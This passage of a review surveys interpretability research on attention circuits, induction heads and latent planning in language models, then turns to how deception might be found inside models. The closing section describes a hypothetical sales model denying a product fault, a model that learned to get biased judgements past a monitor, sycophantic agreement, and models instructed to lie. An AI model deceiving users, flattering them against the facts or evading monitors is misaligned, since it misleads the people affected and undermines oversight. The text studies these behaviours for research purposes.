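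Freezing attention also removed half of the original explanation of induction. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows that information moved from the earlier "Sally" to the end of the prompt, but not that the heads attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, which is the main point of the induction-head account. The researchers called this "a kind of regression". The same problem arose with a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, where the graph traced the answer "B" to the label "B" but did not explain why the model chose that option.

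### Adding attention back

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain where heads attend. If researchers write both residual-stream vectors in the match score as sums of features, with directions f, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

s_ij = Σ_m Σ_n z_m(i) · z_n(j) · (f_m · W_QK · f_nᵀ) + terms for biases and errors

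Each product shows how much one feature at the current position and one at the earlier position together raise or lower the score. With 200 active features at each position, a single score would have 40,000 products, so the researchers sort them by size and examine the largest.

They also had to work out which heads were responsible for each connection in the graph. With transcoders this is difficult, because a connection can pass through many sequences of heads, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of layers. They therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and traced effects only between neighbouring layers. The contribution of one head to a connection is then:

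z_s · z_t · (f_s · W_OV · f_tᵀ) · a_ij

This choice gave up one of the main advantages of transcoders. Effects through MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may be harder to interpret or may hold only for the prompt being studied.

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the new graphs roughly resemble the two-head circuit. One group of heads carries information from "Aunt" to "Sally", where the residual stream then represents the name of an aunt. Later heads attend to "Sally" and copy it. But the matching uses more than the identity of the previous token. The later heads respond partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts and uncles, and the earlier heads match first names with the titles that precede them, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.".

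The researchers tested this by removing the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the input that determines where the later heads attend. The model stopped completing the pattern and produced common aunts' names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the heads to get this effect, and they suspected that other heads were compensating for the change (self-repair). When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions.

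For the multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend to positions with "correct answer" features. Suppressing these features on "1945" and adding them to another option changed the letter the model chose. This result goes further than the Chinchilla study, but it does not explain how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error terms hid most of that computation.

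In another experiment, researchers asked a model whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red. Both graphs led back to features on "banana", which did not explain why one answer was "Yes" and the other "No". The answers differed because one group of attention heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted and another group did so when it did not. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads' queries was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also helped to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. A graph with frozen attention would miss these comparisons because they take place in the heads' match scores.

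The method still explains attention scores but not the final attention weights. The softmax normalizes scores across all positions, so a full account would also have to explain why the head did not attend elsewhere. Other researchers have studied the same problem without attribution graphs. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits scores into interpretable parts and measures how much remains unexplained.

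### Induction heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

With these tools, researchers could again examine individual heads in a production model. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found induction heads throughout Claude 3.5 Haiku. Those in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match on more abstract properties. In one poem, a head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and copied the line break. It differed from a literal induction head only in that it matched vowel sounds instead of identical tokens. This fits the "fuzzy" induction heads that Olsson and colleagues had conjectured, but a mechanism for copying line breaks is far from explaining how the model writes a poem.

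Other heads support the view that narrow tests can mislead. Researchers had studied one early head because it helps track the width of a line of text. Luger and colleagues found that it also connects the pieces of long words and of years. They expected it to do this for every year from 1000 to 1999, which the tokenizer splits the same way, but the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. The individual examples had shown no sign of this limit.

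The head that selects multiple-choice answers had no multiple-choice questions among its strongest examples. It seems to have a broader function, finding content that earlier parts of the network have marked as relevant. The researchers' best guess was that this is a single function, but they could not describe it precisely enough to test it on every example. Olah had argued that a head with one imprecisely described function differs from a head with several functions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to contain both kinds.

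### Circuits of neurons

Researchers may not always need an auxiliary network to trace circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced them directly through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They tested how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They credit their success to two changes in method.

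One was to measure neurons inside the MLP layer, before its second matrix mixes them together. Earlier comparisons had used the layer's output, where the individual coordinates have no special role. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The other was a better way of estimating each neuron's importance. With v for the neuron's activation on the original prompt, v′ for its activation on the altered one, and m for the model's preference for the correct verb:

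importance = (v − v′) · ∂m/∂v

They compute the gradient with attention and other nonlinear steps frozen, as in attribution graphs. This takes one backward pass instead of the ten used by the standard method they compared it with.

Arora and colleagues found that a circuit of about 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and that ablating those neurons removed almost all of it. Circuits of sparse-autoencoder features had to be at least as large to perform as well. When they repeated the study of cities, states and capitals, they found small groups of neurons that represent the state, which is the intermediate step, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

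These results may be compatible with those of Ameisen and colleagues, whose cross-layer transcoders outperformed neurons on every measure they used, because the two studies made different comparisons. Ameisen and colleagues measured how interpretable the units were and how completely the graphs traced an output to its inputs, and they discarded weakly active neurons. Arora and colleagues measured how few units could control a behaviour, and compared neurons mainly with sparse autoencoders. A circuit can be small and accurate even if each neuron in it is hard to describe. Subject-verb agreement is also a simple task, so the result does not show that neurons would be as convenient for a more complex one.

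Neurons have a clear advantage for researchers with limited resources because they require no extra training and leave no reconstruction errors. Using neurons does not solve the problem of attention, which Arora and colleagues still freeze.

### Open models and automatic labels

In May 2025, Anthropic released an open-source library for producing attribution graphs and a website where anyone can explore them (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Hanna and Ameisen used the library in 2026 for what they called the largest study of feature circuits in open models. Their transcoders covered Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and they tested the 32-billion-parameter version only by observing its outputs.

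The compute needed for training is one obstacle to extending this work. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours, or 18 times as long for a model 4.5 times the size, partly because they assumed more features and longer training. A university group might not be able to afford this for many models, though a laboratory could.

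Several teams have tried to reduce the human work of labelling and grouping features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to cluster them. *ADAG* (2026) presents a pipeline that traces a circuit of neurons, clusters them by their role in it, and describes each cluster. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) took the simpler approach of giving the feature descriptions directly to a language model. On prompts like the Dallas one, the model produced a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 cases. The team also annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text automatically and had a language model flag interesting ones for people to review.

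The 97% figure comes from a task where researchers already knew which intermediate step to look for. Finding an unexpected mechanism is harder to score, and Patel and colleagues presented the Wikipedia experiment only as a proof of concept. If this kind of search works, it could save much of the reading time that makes long replies impractical to trace, but it depends on accurate descriptions of the features.

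Descriptions of features can be wrong even when people write them. Ameisen and colleagues found mistakes in their own labels when they studied addition. Unlike with most concepts, they could check each feature completely, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They had thought that one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9.

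A correct description of when a feature is active may also fail to predict what it does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that respond to "green" and promote similar words. When the model had to name the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. But when the model had to give the hexadecimal code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

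In a preliminary test, they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick the feature that would change the output from groups of three to five similar candidates. They scored its rankings as:

(rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and random ranking averages 0.5. The model scored 0.457, hardly better than chance, when it was given only the texts on which each feature was most active. Its score improved to 0.381 when it was also given the later features each one connects to, and to 0.355 when the words each feature directly promotes were added as well. The test covered only ten groups, but it suggests that automatic labels cannot yet replace steering experiments.

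## What has been found about planning inside models

Steering experiments are especially important in research on planning because a model can represent a future word without using that representation when it writes. These experiments have given good evidence that some language models plan ahead, but usually for a single word a short distance away.

### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen divide latent planning into two parts and require both. Let r be an internal representation of a word or concept t. In forward planning, r causes the model to output t, with at least one other token in between. In backward planning, r also causes the model to write words that prepare for t. If w stands for the words before t when r is intact, and w′ for the words the model writes when researchers suppress r, the conditions are roughly:

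forward: P(t) > P(t | r suppressed)

backward: P(t | w) > P(t | w′)

One example of forward planning alone is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from naming Austin later. But "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was, so the representation doesn't affect the choice of "is".

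A probe tests neither condition, as Hanna and Ameisen showed with children's stories. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for another sentence that introduced an animal. They then trained probes on the final token of the prompt to predict the animal. In Llama-3 8B, the probes reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). An earlier study had treated similar results as evidence of planning.

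Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a story that led to a different animal. In every model they tested this way, the output switched to the second animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and the original animal usually still appeared. The words before the animal were also not very specific to it. For example, almost any animal could replace the fox in "a small, curious fox".

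### The rabbit couplet

A rhyming couplet is a convenient test of planning because the first line restricts how the second can end but leaves its earlier words open. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model improvised, writing a sensible line and finding a rhyme only at the last word.

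The attribution graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline token between the two lines. Features for the rhyming sound were active on "it", the last word of the first line. These features activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline, before the model had written any of the second line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed the features for both candidate words and added one for "green", testing this at one token at a time. This affected the final word only at the newline.

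The researchers traced what led the model to write "like" to find out whether the plan shaped the rest of the line. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which promoted "like". Suppressing "rabbit" changed the wording in the middle of the line to suit "habit". The model therefore met both conditions on this prompt.

The researchers next inserted "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. Sometimes it rewrote the line convincingly. After a first line about moonlight, it changed "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In other cases, it did little to prepare for the new word, as when a poem about a bot named Claude continued "who tried to be helpful and green".

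The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. The 70% figure doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it measures how often the model follows a plan that researchers insert, not how often it makes its own.

There is some evidence of the same behaviour in a later model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method in which one language model turns an activation into text and another rebuilds the activation from that text. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the text shows Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". But like the output of a probe, this text does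 not show whether the model uses the plan.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in open Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They began with tasks in which a word must agree with one that comes after it, such as "an" before "accountant" in a sentence about financial records. For the choice between "a" and "an", they used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an".

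A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so recall was measured separately for each article, as the share of cases needing that article in which the model chose it. Recall for "a" was above 0.8 in every model. The two smallest models never chose "an". Recall for "an" rose through the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models but exceeded 0.8 only at 14 billion.

A second task shows that small models can work out a coming word and still fail to choose the verb that fits it. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model should write "is", because the next word is "1". Models below 8 billion parameters mostly wrote "are", even though they could do the subtraction. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, these models still gave the right number, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". The 14-billion-parameter model gave the right number much less often after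 the wrong verb. If the researchers wrote "is", it tended to answer "1" whatever the correct number was.

In the attribution graphs for the article task, features for "accountant" were active on the last word of the prompt and activated features that promote "an". Setting the planned-word features to zero harmed performance only when "an" was correct. Boosting them helped the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models as well as the largest, while boosting random features did not help. Hanna and Ameisen call the mechanism in these mid-sized models "nascent". When these models wrongly chose "a", they had far fewer planned-word features active than when they chose correctly.

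The "accountant" features influence the choice of article mostly through other features. The researchers tested whether they instead raise the score of "an" directly, by pointing in a similar direction to its output vector. When the researchers boosted the "accountant" features while holding all other features fixed, the effect was much weaker, and it lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it.

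The model might also store "an accountant" as if it were one long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where models also plan. That is a good answer for the counting task, but models might still store common phrases such as "an accountant" this way.

Results in other languages were mixed. In Spanish, where the article must match the gender of the noun that follows, recall of the feminine "la" never exceeded 0.6, and the models had few features for the planned noun. Chinese nouns require particular measure words, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". When the researchers swapped the planned-noun features between ten Chinese sentences, the measure word changed as expected in about 20% of cases in the least responsive model and 52% in the most responsive.

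### Couplets in Qwen-3

The article task requires a model to prepare only one word. Hanna and Ameisen tested longer plans by having Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, or about 80% if vowel-only rhymes such as "craze" and "page" count.

The researchers then steered the rhyme at the end of the first line. They multiplied the features for the original rhyme sound by −3 and the features for a sound from another couplet by 7. The larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. These models often failed to rhyme even without steering, so the success rate is better than it looks.

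Steering also changed the words before the rhyme, but the new words did not make the new rhyme more likely. The researchers removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines, then steered the model towards the new rhyme as it completed each one. It was equally likely to produce that rhyme after either version.

The difference between Qwen-3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku may partly reflect what each model represents in advance. Haiku had features for the word "rabbit", whereas the Qwen-3 features stood for a sound such as "-ayed". Many words share a sound, so the sound alone gives a model little basis for choosing one sentence structure over another.

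Hanna and Ameisen did find hints of shorter plans. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active in the 14-billion-parameter model before it wrote "in the night". When they used features like this to steer the model's continuations of ordinary stories, it sometimes wrote a phrase that suited the target word, such as "had a recurring dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of the steered outputs contained the target word, stayed coherent and adapted the wording to fit it.

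### Planning a rhyme or looking back at it

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion. They report implicit planning in all 23 open models they tested, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Instead of training transcoders, they computed a steering vector for each pair of rhyme sounds, A and B:

v = 1.5 · (mean activation on lines ending in B − mean activation on lines ending in A)

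In most models, adding the steering vector v at a single token near the end of the first line produced rhymes with B about as often as the unsteered model rhymed correctly.

The regeneration test for backward planning took a second line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", deleted its last word and the whole first line, and had the model complete what was left. If the model had chosen the earlier words to fit a planned ending, it should still tend to pick a word with the same rhyme. All the models did so more often than chance, and lines written while a model was steered toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme at similar rates.

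The two studies tested preparation differently. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model chose the final word, which could hide a small contribution from the preceding words. Maar and colleagues removed the steered line, so their test is probably more sensitive, but its results may also reflect shared subject matter rather than planning. A first line ending in "night" is likely to be followed by one about darkness or stars, which could well end in "light" even if the model had not chosen the rhyme in advance. Comparing the result with how often other rhymes appear does not rule this out.

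The studies also disagree about how small models choose between "a" and "an", partly because they tested different things. Maar and colleagues found that steering towards a noun shifted this choice in all 23 models. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models chose correctly without steering. A small model may connect the noun to the article, but too weakly to overcome its bias towards "a".

Steering the last word of the first line has another problem. If researchers replace the internal representation of "fright" with that of "fear", even a model that doesn't compute the rhyme until the very end would rhyme with "fear", because it would use the replaced representation. The newline is a better place to test because it has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information there must have come from earlier in the text.

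*Where's the Plan?* compares these two positions using activation patching. The researchers copied another prompt's activations at one position, in all layers. The table shows how often the second line then took that prompt's rhyme.

| Model | Last word of first line | Newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

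Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, was the only model in the patching study that relied on the newline. When the researchers patched one layer at a time, the influence of the last word fell sharply around layer 30 and that of the newline rose to a peak of 63%. This estimate is rough (confidence interval 48% to 78%) because it comes from five pairs of prompts, but a separate steering experiment with much more data found the same shift. Maar and colleagues also found strong effects at the newline in Gemma-3-27B, and in Gemma 2 9B, which the patching study did not include. Size alone therefore doesn't determine where a model stores the rhyme.

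Probe results were misleading. In Gemma and the largest Qwen3 and Llama models, probes predicted the rhyming word better from activations at the newline than from those at the first word of the next line, but patching the newline had almost no effect in Qwen3 or Llama. Even in Gemma-3-27B, the patching results concern only forward planning, because the researchers measured which rhyme appeared, not whether the words before it helped set up the rhyme.

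### Planning and improvisation in code

The carrot couplet produced a different result in a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that the model planned its continuation, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the final word, where features for sound combined with features for compulsion, which apparently came from "had to grab".

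Their method requires a planning feature to meet two criteria. First, the feature must strongly promote a token that appears later in the output. Second, suppressing the feature at an early position must change the next token and at least one token after it, and must make the promoted token disappear.

The researchers applied these criteria to 60 short programming problems that the instruction-tuned model had solved. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, but could not clearly classify the other 36. One planning case was a program to sort pairs by their second element. When the model was about to write a comma, features were already promoting the "1" that it would write eight tokens later to select the second element. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests.

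It's debatable how much this shows. If the model closes the bracket, it has no reason to write the "1", so the missing "1" adds little evidence. The main evidence for a plan is that the suppressed features also promoted "1", but the researchers found that some features meeting both criteria seemed mostly unrelated to the task. They also excluded cases where suppression produced nonsense, since this might reflect general damage instead of a lost plan.

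Nainani and colleagues, Maar and colleagues, and Hanna and Ameisen used different tests, but all found that planning differs between models. They also found some planning in base models, before the instruction tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Gemma's base model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. In one failure, it was planning towards both a correct and an incorrect formula, and suppressing the incorrect plan produced the right answer. Maar and colleagues found stronger planning in instruction-tuned models, but tuning does not strengthen planning uniformly. In Qwen-3, it improved the choice between "is" and "are" and slightly worsened the choice between "a" and "an".

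Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan task by task. They think a model learns to plan for a task if it has the capacity and if planning reduces its training loss enough. In successful circuits, features for a planned word often activate other features that choose the words before it, but a model doesn't use the same planning circuit for every task. Maar and colleagues similarly found that the two attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma 2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions.

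This makes planning harder to detect than induction. Researchers can test any model for induction heads on the same random tokens, but a test for couplet planning might miss the planning behind a choice between "a" and "an", let alone a plan to hide a bug. The motif may still carry over between models and tasks, and researchers can use it to decide what sort of connection to look for.

### An induction-like part of the couplet circuit

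Qwen-3's rhyming circuit has a part that resembles an induction head. According to Hanna and Ameisen, the larger models begin the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, "near end of line" features become active and cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line, where "end of line" features are active. The heads copy the rhyme sound from there, which helps the model choose the last word.

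The researchers tested each step on couplets that the models had rhymed correctly. When they suppressed the "end of line" features in the first line, or the "near end" features in the second, all but the smallest model rhymed less than 20% of the time. Boosting the "near end" features early in the second line made the rhyme come more than two tokens sooner, and sometimes the model then kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". They also identified the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line depended most on the "near end" features. Redirecting that attention to the start of the text also made the models rhyme less often, though the effect was smaller.

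Like induction heads, the rhyming heads match the current position with an earlier one and copy information from it. But they match by position in a line of verse instead of by repeated token, and they copy a sound instead of a token. They are therefore closer to the "fuzzy" induction heads that Olsson and colleagues conjectured than to heads that continue a repeated string.

None of the couplet studies makes this comparison, so it is only an interpretation. Researchers could test it by measuring how the rhyming heads behave on repeated random tokens and by checking whether removing a model's strongest induction heads stops it from rhyming.

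Attention heads also copy the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, but they do it before the second line begins. *Where's the Plan?* traces this to five heads in layers 28 and 30. In three of them, at least 95% of the newline's attention went to the last word of the first line. To test the heads' effect separately, the researchers ran the original prompt with only that word's activations replaced and recorded each head's output at the newline. They then inserted the recorded outputs into a run of the unchanged prompt. When they inserted the outputs of all five heads, the second line took the new rhyme 57% of the time, close to the 63% from replacing everything at the newline in the best single layer. Inserting outputs from randomly chosen heads had no effect.

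In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyme into the second line. They attended to the end of the first line throughout, but contributed to the predictions only at certain positions, usually near the end. In four example couplets, replacing the two heads' outputs with their outputs under steering reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the next word.

The induction-like part explains how a model can rhyme, but not how it plans. A model that can look back at the first line when it needs a rhyme has less need to prepare one in advance, and Qwen-3 seems mostly to look back. An induction head also copies something already in the text, whereas "rabbit" did not appear in the couplet's first line. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find a word that fitted both the sound and the subject, and then use it to choose "like". These steps make the couplet an example of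 planning, and nothing in the induction circuit corresponds to them.

### Planning in chess and Sokoban

Networks that play games may be a better simple model of planning than networks that repeat tokens. Nainani and colleagues describe two examples. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network chess program. They used probes designed for chess and found representations of the program's best moves up to three ply ahead (a ply is one player's turn). *Where's the Plan?* describes their results as mechanistic evidence that the network had learned to look ahead.

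In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them. They identified vectors that encode the sequence of box moves needed to solve the puzzle. A careless early push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so the order of actions matters in a way that it does not for a repeated token.

These games fit Hanna and Ameisen's general definition of planning. Each game has a definite goal, and researchers can compare the network's planned moves with a known solution. In an open-ended conversation, they may not know the model's goal.

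But Nainani and colleagues point out that both studies fixed in advance how far ahead to look and relied on tools specific to the game. A language model has no board on which researchers could look for its next ten moves. The studies show that training can produce planning without anyone programming it, but not that language models use the same mechanism.

Training may explain part of the difference. In its first stage of training, a language model predicts each word of an existing text. If it fails to predict "an", the text supplies "an" anyway, and the model can still predict "accountant" at the next step. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this reduces the pressure to prepare for later words. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs has to continue from its earlier choices, as the Sokoban agent does, so it may face more pressure to plan. Comparing base with instruction-tuned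 models doesn't test this directly, because instruction tuning can involve several kinds of training.

### Plans that a model writes down

A language model working on a long task can write down its plan instead of keeping it in its activations. For example, it can write that it will reproduce a bug, find the cause and then change the code, and later forward passes can take that text as input. For safety, it matters how much planning a model can do without writing any of it down.

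Xu (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used path-finding problems to test how many steps a model can plan within a single forward pass. Training rewarded only correct final answers, so the models had to discover the intermediate steps themselves. Tiny transformers trained from scratch learned strategies of up to three steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4 managed seven when given worked examples in the prompt. Discovering a strategy was harder than carrying it out. No model learned a strategy of more than five steps in training, but the learned strategies then worked on problems that required up to eight.

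If similar limits apply elsewhere, models may need to write out longer plans unless developers explicitly teach them to do that planning internally. Xu takes this as some support for monitoring what models write. But the result comes from only one kind of artificial task. Even a few hidden steps could still matter if they determine what the model writes next.

The studies of couplets and articles cover only a small part of what an agent does during a long task. An agent may produce thousands of tokens, run programs and revise its plan when they fail. An early sentence can influence a much later decision, through the written text as well as through activations. An attribution graph for one token can show that the model drew on the earlier sentence, but not why the model wrote it.

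Hanna and Ameisen propose extending the graphs from single words to actions, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion. Researchers would first find a direction in the activations that corresponds to the action, then trace its causes. This might help when no single word reveals a hidden goal. But each graph would still explain only one decision, and finding the right direction is a separate problem.

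Sentence-level causal analysis studies the written plan itself. A researcher replaces one sentence of the model's reasoning, lets the model continue many times, and compares the final answers with those it gives when the sentence is intact. If s_i is the original sentence and s′_i a replacement with a different meaning, its effect on the probability of an answer A is:

effect(s_i) = P(A | s_1 … s_i) − P(A | s_1 … s_i−1, s′_i)

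For example, if a model chooses a certain repair in 80% of continuations with the original sentence and in 30% with the replacement, the effect is 50 percentage points. Maar and colleagues' regeneration test uses the same idea on a smaller scale, measuring how much the words already written make a particular ending more likely.

The method does not need access to activations, and it can follow an influence across many forward passes. It can still take a lot of compute. For a reply of 100 sentences and 2,000 tokens, sampling 50 new continuations per sentence, averaging 1,000 tokens each, means generating about 5 million tokens. This work is mostly automatic, unlike interpreting attribution graphs. For an agent, each continuation might also need a fresh copy of the files and programs the agent was using.

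A sentence in a model's reasoning can matter even if changing it has little effect, because the model may write the same idea again a few lines later, much as another component can compensate when researchers ablate an attention head. Changing the reasoning might also make little difference if the model settled on its answer before writing any of it. A large effect shows that the sentence influenced the result, but not how the model used it or whether it states the model's actual reason for what it did next.

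## What has been found about deception inside models

Strategic deception requires trying to mislead someone to serve a goal. A model's written reasoning can misdescribe how it reached an answer without any such attempt. Researchers have found some of the internal mechanisms that strategic deception would require, but mostly in models told or trained to deceive.

### What a mechanism would have to contain

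Consider again the customer-service model that denies a fault in a product to protect a sales target. A mechanism for this denial would need at least four parts:

- Truth: a representation of the fact that the product is faulty.
- Audience: a representation of what the customer knows, and of what they would believe after hearing the answer.
- Goal: something that makes the sale count in favour of an answer.
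- Selection: a step that combines these and makes the false answer win over the true one.

Researchers can test most of these parts by changing one at a time and watching the answer. Without the sales target, the model should admit the fault. It should also stop denying the fault if the customer has already read an engineer's report on it, since a denial would achieve nothing. The model's representation of the product is harder to test alone. A model trying to make the sale will say "no fault" whether or not there is one, so altering that representation may change nothing. Researchers can see its effect only when they also disable the goal or the selection step and the answer starts to follow the facts.

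*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* draws on animal research to distinguish behaviour that merely misleads an audience from behaviour chosen for its effect on what the audience believes. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play in the garden, because whining has worked before. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. To tell a habit like the dog's from a bluff, researchers have to vary what the audience believes and see whether the behaviour changes. The same question arises about a model that got its bias past a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality, by learning to describe loan applicants of certain nationalities more critically. The model might have planned this or only learned a habit, and the paper considers a habit more likely because the training was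 so narrow.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and does not admit it, though nothing in the program favours misleading anyone. For a language model, he proposes looking at the scores of the two possible reports before the software picks a token:

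m = logit(false report) − logit(true report)

A positive m means that the model favors the falsehood, though perhaps for a reason unrelated to strategy. A higher m after a trade than after no trade would be evidence of strategy, because a false report protects the gains from a trade, while falsely confessing to a trade would gain nothing.

### Why such behaviour is hard to trace

An attribution graph has to start from an output token. If a model acting as a seller denies that a product has a fault, the graph can start from the token "No". But a model that leaves out the fault may write nothing false, and no output token represents the omission.

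Sampling also makes deception harder to explain. Suppose a model gives the honest answer a probability of 70% and the false one 30%, and the software randomly picks the false one. A graph can help explain the 30% probability, but not the random pick. The model may then write several paragraphs that fit the false answer, and a reader could mistake their consistency for a plan.

Natural examples are also scarce. Developers train assistants to be honest, so researchers often use fictional situations that encourage deception. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model guards a secret facility and the President asks about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When researchers asked it who would write prompts like those in MASK, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher.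 It may have been playing a role without intending to deceive anyone.

In other cases, the prompt may change what the model takes to be true. When researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very difficult to persuade it otherwise. If Gemini had accepted the prompt, its claim to be Qwen was not a lie. Another prompt included a warning that the correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help the user build a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong answer and then explained that it was trying to obstruct the user, which a model trying to deceive would be unlikely to do. A researcher who labelled all these answers as deception and looked for a shared circuit might instead find one for role-play or for following instructions.

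### Registering that a claim is false

Models often agree with users who state something untrue, which researchers call sycophancy. The model may have missed the error, or it may have registered the error and agreed anyway. Only the second resembles deception. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, tried to distinguish the two cases in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

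The method scores each attention head by how much its output differs between two sets of prompts:

w_h = ‖(v̄_h⁺ − v̄_h⁻) · W_O,h‖

Here v̄_h⁺ and v̄_h⁻ are the head's average value vectors on the two sets, and W_O,h is the matrix through which it writes to the residual stream. One comparison was between users who asserted wrong and right answers to trivia questions, and the other was between false and true statements with no user's opinion attached. Mostly the same heads scored highest in both. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 were the same, where chance would give about one. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%.

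Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that these heads control deference rather than knowledge. On this account, the heads carry a signal that the user is wrong, which normally helps the model resist agreeing, and when the model agrees anyway, something later in the network has overridden the signal.

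This is causal evidence that information about truth affects whether a model agrees, but the evidence is stronger for some models than for others. Qwen3-8B's accuracy also stayed the same without its shared heads, but it was 50% before and after, which is no better than guessing if true and false statements were equally common. In models with 70 billion parameters, replacing the heads' outputs with averages had no clear effect, perhaps because other heads compensated. Removing the corresponding direction from the residual stream still raised sycophancy in Llama-3.3-70B by 27 percentage points.

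Pandey makes no claim about intent, and a model can agree with a user without any further goal. When Meta updated Llama-3.1-70B to version 3.3, sycophancy fell tenfold, but the shared heads remained. This bears on safety because training can evidently reduce a behaviour without removing the components behind it.

### Following an instruction to lie

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, followed lies through Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" They defined the rate of lying as:

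P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | intent to lie)

They compared this with the rate of wrong answers when the model had no reason to lie, which they called hallucination.

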